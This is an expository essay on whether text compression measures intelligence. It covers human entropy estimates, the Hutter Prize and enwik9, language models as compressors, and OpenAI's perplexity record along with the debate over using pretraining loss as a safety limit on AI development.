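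In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King measured confidence by having people bet. A player divides a sum of money among the 27 symbols, and the bet on the correct one pays 27 times the stake. If the player starts with one unit of money and has Sₙ after n characters, the estimate is

log₂ 27 − (log₂ Sₙ) / n bits per character

A player who always bets 40% of their money on the correct symbol multiplies their money by 10.8 each time, which gives 1.32 bpc, close to Cover and King's result of about 1.3. The method overestimates the entropy unless the player bets perfectly, because worse bets make English look less predictable than it is.

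Mahoney took Shannon's result as about 1 bit per character (bpc), which would compress enwik9 to 125 MB. By that standard nncp, at 0.86 bits per byte, predicts better than people. Hutter prefers the low end of Shannon's range, 0.6 bpc or 75 MB, and by that standard nncp is still well behind people.

This comparison means little, as the high end of the range shows. At 1.3 bpc, enwik9 would compress to 162.5 MB, and 31 programs in Mahoney's March 2026 table do better. One of them, nanozipltcb, works mainly by sorting characters by their context and finishes in about a minute. If the human figures applied to enwik9, this program would predict text about as well as Cover and King's players.

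The human estimates don't apply to enwik9, because Shannon's and Cover and King's subjects worked with simplified text. A program compressing enwik9 also has to predict capitals, digits and punctuation, which is harder. But markup fills about a quarter of the file, and much of it is repetitive and takes few bits to encode. If nncp used 0.3 bits per byte on the markup, for example, it would be using 1.04 on the rest, and its apparent lead over Mahoney's figure would disappear. The programs also learn from hundreds of millions of bytes of the same encyclopedia before they reach the later articles. None of the human experiments used enwik9, so there is no human score to compare with the programs' scores.

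### Tuning to one file

The markup also affects comparisons between programs. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, objects that the winners exploit XML and formatting and overfit to enwik9, and questions whether this makes them more intelligent. The rules openly allow overfitting, since a program need not work on any other file. 1% of the record is only 1.1 MB, and someone could plausibly save that much by handling links and tables more cleverly.

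Hutter replies that markup is also human-made and part of human knowledge. He also expects tuning to have limited effect, because a program that learns rules from the data will beat one with thousands of hand-written rules and will compress other texts well. The record so far supports both men, since Orav and Knoll's changes include both grammatical word classes, which should help with any English text, and special handling of wiki templates and web tags. The total doesn't show how much each kind of change contributed.

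Machine learning researchers usually deal with overfitting by testing on held-out text. Hutter rejects this because the test text can leak into the training data, or a contestant can hide it in the program. Counting the program's size in the score prevents memorising but does little against repeated tuning. Someone who tries a thousand settings and keeps the best one for enwik9 adds only the few bytes needed to store it. Unlike Hutter, *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026), which covers another contest, reports that its results confirm the importance of hidden tests and outside data for judging whether compressors generalise.

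### The models that the size charge excludes

In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026), Gwern, a writer on AI, objects to counting the decompressor's size in the score. Gwern argues that this rule prevents cheating but also excludes the very large models that have driven recent progress in AI. If an extra terabyte of weights saves a model 0.01 bits (0.00125 bytes) per byte of text, the model must compress 800 terabytes of text to offset the added size. The limit is far tighter on enwik9, where a model with 106 MB of weights would lose to tufazip even if it predicted every character perfectly. Gwern concludes that in 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, apart from giving researchers two convenient test files.

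Hutter answers that large networks can learn online, as nncp does, or that the contest could move to a larger body of text. He also doesn't want the prize to go to whoever can afford the most computing. But online learning doesn't fully meet Gwern's objection, because each program still has to learn English from a single gigabyte. This tests how efficiently a program learns, but it can't measure what a model knows after training on a large part of the internet, which is what most people want to know when they ask how capable a modern language model is.

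Gwern would stop counting the decompressor's size and instead test models on text that doesn't exist yet. Contestants would train on any public text and submit their models, and the organisers would score them on the edits people made to Wikipedia over the following month or year, with a fixed limit on computing. Every contestant would also receive the current champion's predictions, so that only improvements on them would earn points. This would prevent memorising without penalising size, and it would favour models that can predict which facts will go out of date. But it would lose some of what Mahoney liked about compression, because the test text would keep changing, scores from different years would not be comparable, and nobody could get a result without waiting for the edits.

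OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest of 2026 limited each entry to 16 million bytes and ten minutes of training on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, then scored it in bits per byte on held-out text. One entry from April, *New SOTA* (2026), reports 1.001 bits per byte, compared with 1.081 for the previous leader. It combined a neural network with PPM, a method from the 1980s that counts which characters have followed the current context, and it learned from each part of the test text after that part had been scored.

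## Do language models that compress better also think better?

By 2023 Mahoney thought that large language models had confirmed his 2006 claim. Programs trained mainly to predict text could answer questions, translate and write code, which is good evidence that learning to predict text produces general ability. Claim (c) is stronger, because it means that the better of any two compressors is also the more intelligent. Testing it requires comparing models.

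Mahoney may not have influenced those models. Speech researchers were already scoring language models by perplexity when he proposed his benchmark, and he cited their work. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists his 1999 paper among several that tied compression to intelligence. But developers train their models to minimise a quantity that goes back to Shannon, and they had practical reasons to use it whether or not they had heard of a compression contest.

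### Language models as compressors

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues turned Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, into a compressor by passing its predictions to an arithmetic coder. They fed it 2,048 bytes at a time, and it shrank enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size, or 0.66 bits per byte, well ahead of nncp's 0.86.

That figure excludes the model's weights. At two bytes each, they would add about 140 GB to the decompressor, 140 times the size of the file it restores. Chinchilla's training text also included Wikipedia. When the researchers counted the weights, their best neural network on enwik9 was a Transformer with only 3.2 million of them, which compressed the file to nearly 18% of its original size. Counted the same way, nncp reaches 10.7%.

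Chinchilla also compressed images and speech surprisingly well, although its developers had trained it mostly on text. It shrank patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard lossless image format. It shrank recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard lossless audio format. The likely explanation is that a model trained on enough text also learns to recognise and continue whatever pattern it is shown. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and 2,048 bytes are plenty to reveal that. This is a sign of generality, but continuing a pattern of pixels doesn't require understanding what the photograph shows.

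### Do better compressors get better scores?

Huang and colleagues tested claim (c) more directly. They measured how well 31 public language models compressed three bodies of text: 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of mostly Python code and 101 million of mathematics papers. They used text from mid to late 2023 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They then compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematical reasoning.

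In each of the three areas, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, so models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. Squaring the correlation gives 0.90, which means a straight-line fit accounts for about 90% of the variation in average scores. Most individual benchmarks showed the same linear pattern.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, since a model predicts better when it has more of the preceding text. They also checked whether each model had trained on the benchmark questions. If a model assigned high probabilities to even the least likely tokens in a question, that question was probably in its training data.

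But they did not count the size of the weights, arguing that it becomes negligible over enough text. Spread over the 131 million characters of web text used here, though, the weights of a 70-billion-weight model would add about 8,500 bits per character. The result therefore concerns prediction with model size left out, which is a different quantity from the totals on Mahoney's list.

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested code models on more programming languages and tasks, and found a logarithmic relation. The paper suggests that the earlier straight line was part of a logarithmic curve, seen over a limited range. Better compressors still scored higher, so this does little to weaken claim (c), but the same saving in bits corresponds to different gains in ability at different points on the curve.

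A correlation between compression and benchmark scores across models is hard to interpret, because a developer with more computing power can train a larger model on more text, which both lowers bits per character and raises scores. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren for a similar reason: older children have bigger feet and more schooling. Someone who didn't know the children's ages could use shoe size to estimate how well they read, but this would stop working if half of them were taught to read early.

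Researchers can separate the effect of size from that of compression by following models of different sizes through training and comparing a small model late in its training with a large one early on. A study that did this found that perplexity strongly predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks, whatever the model's size. This is better evidence for (c) than a correlation across finished models. Early in training, the models also learned to give higher probability to grammatical sentences containing falsehoods. Only the larger models later learned to give such sentences lower probability. So a model can compress better by becoming more fluent, before it has learned what is true.

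Code length can also rank two models in the wrong order on a plain test of knowledge, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose model A answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and always puts 60% probability on the answer it favours. Encoding the true answers with its predictions takes 0.85 bits per question. Model B gets 90% right but always puts 99.9% on the answer it favours, so each mistake adds about 10 bits. It averages 1.00 bits per question, which is worse compression than A's even though B knows more. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off in general and finds that a more confident model gets lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

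### OpenAI's record

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an argument close to Mahoney's, with figures to support it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most of the techniques in modern AI as ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Pachocki treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent, and links to Shannon's source coding theorem to explain why.

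His figures are log-perplexities on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Log-perplexity is cross-entropy per token, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Raising e to the negative of the figure gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token. The log-perplexities and milestones below come from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of the post.

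| Model | Log-perplexity per token | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

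If the tokens are comparable, the newest model in the table would compress OpenAI's code into a file about 16% smaller than GPT-4 would. Rhatushnyak achieved a saving of about the same size on enwik8 in eleven years of tuning, but the newest model's saving came with solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. The same percentage saving can evidently accompany very different gains in ability, depending on the text and on how the program achieved it.

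The record also shows loss suddenly starting to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

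One reason to be careful with the second line is that it covers less than a year, while the first covers more than three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

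He also says the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If a new scheme packs 10% more text into each token, log-perplexity per token rises by about 10% even if the model predicts the text equally well. The change could hide progress between those two models, but it would not explain an acceleration two years later.

Nobody knows the entropy of the text, either. Cross-entropy can't fall below it, and only the excess over that floor reflects the model's errors. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a cross-entropy between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve the excess if the floor is 0.60, but would remove only about a sixth of it if the floor is 0.30.

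OpenAI's measure and Mahoney's use the same quantity but deter memorising differently. Mahoney adds the program's size to the score, while OpenAI keeps the test code out of training. OpenAI doesn't count size, so anything a model learned elsewhere can improve its score. This answers Gwern's complaint that the Hutter Prize excludes the models people care about. However, everyone else has to trust OpenAI's results because only OpenAI can run the test, whereas anyone can check a result on Mahoney's benchmark by downloading enwik9.

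Ord objected that a test on code would exaggerate newer models' progress, because they train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), found some evidence against this. Across 19 models with public weights, perplexities on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection correlated strongly, and swapping one for another did not change his main result.

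### Using loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the record to propose a safety measure. Tests of particular skills go out of date because models soon reach the top score, while perplexity has been the same measure for years. He suggests that all developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would exceed a limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Then the next limit would apply.

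Pachocki's reason for urgency is what happened in mathematics. According to KIberblick, solutions to old open problems began appearing one after another in a single company chat thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research itself as early as 2027.

Claim (c) requires only that perplexity put models in the right order, but the proposal also requires a limit set below the level at which some dangerous ability appears. Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will arrive between 0.68 and 0.70, and that perhaps nobody is testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

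A limit also reverses the incentive. Mahoney's contestants want a low score, which is hard to get without predicting well because the decompressor is counted. A company working under a limit would want its score to look high, which is easy to do. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. A single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, however capable it was.

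Two weeks after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them. Developers can change the measured loss by organising training or formatting the test differently. A limit could push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Loss also doesn't measure the ability that reinforcement learning adds, and this drawback bears most directly on claim (c).

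### What later training adds

Developers build a modern AI system in two stages. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing code that works. Log-perplexity describes the base model only, so two systems built on the same base get the same figure however differently they perform. The summary by oaoage gives Kaplan's examples, with scores on an index of overall capability:

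| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

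OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. So claim (c) is false as it stands for systems with different later training, since the better compressor can be the much weaker system.

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexities although they were released almost three years apart. By his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and from training after pretraining, and pretraining began to matter again with GPT-5.3. Log-perplexity alone would therefore not have shown most of the progress in AI during those years.

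Ivanov estimated how much of the recent progress in language models depended on better compression. He predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from each base model's perplexity and each reasoning model's release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that pace (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) did not depend on better compression. If this carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

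His result also supports a narrower form of claim (c), that better compressors tend to be more capable among models released at about the same time, when their developers had similar methods of later training available. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and models with lower perplexity tended to score higher than their release dates alone would predict.

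Pachocki accepts that written reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity, but he describes later methods as "harnessing" intelligence that the model gained in pretraining. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting it use that knowledge. On this view, GPT-4o and o3 started with nearly the same potential, and OpenAI made better use of it in o3.

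This answer has some support. Pachocki associates the first usable step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4's level of loss, which suggests that reinforcement learning needs a good enough predictor to work on. But the answer is hard to test, because anyone can describe any gain from later training as potential that was already there. It would be more informative if a given loss limited how much later training could achieve, but nobody has shown where such a limit lies. Ivanov's models were still improving at fixed perplexity after 18 months, and his method could not have revealed a limit because he fitted a straight line.

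Even if Pachocki is right, the loss indicates only how intelligent a program could become with the right further training, while Mahoney wanted to measure how intelligent it already is. Further training can also make the compression score worse. Huang and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their main comparison because such models predict the responses in structured exchanges rather than arbitrary text. An assistant that is more useful than its base model may therefore compress Wikipedia less well.

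A compressor could reason before predicting each symbol, as long as the decompressor repeated the same reasoning. The compressed file would be smaller wherever this improved the predictions. The saving would usually be slight, as it was for the patient's allergy in the doctor's letter, and might take a great deal of computation.
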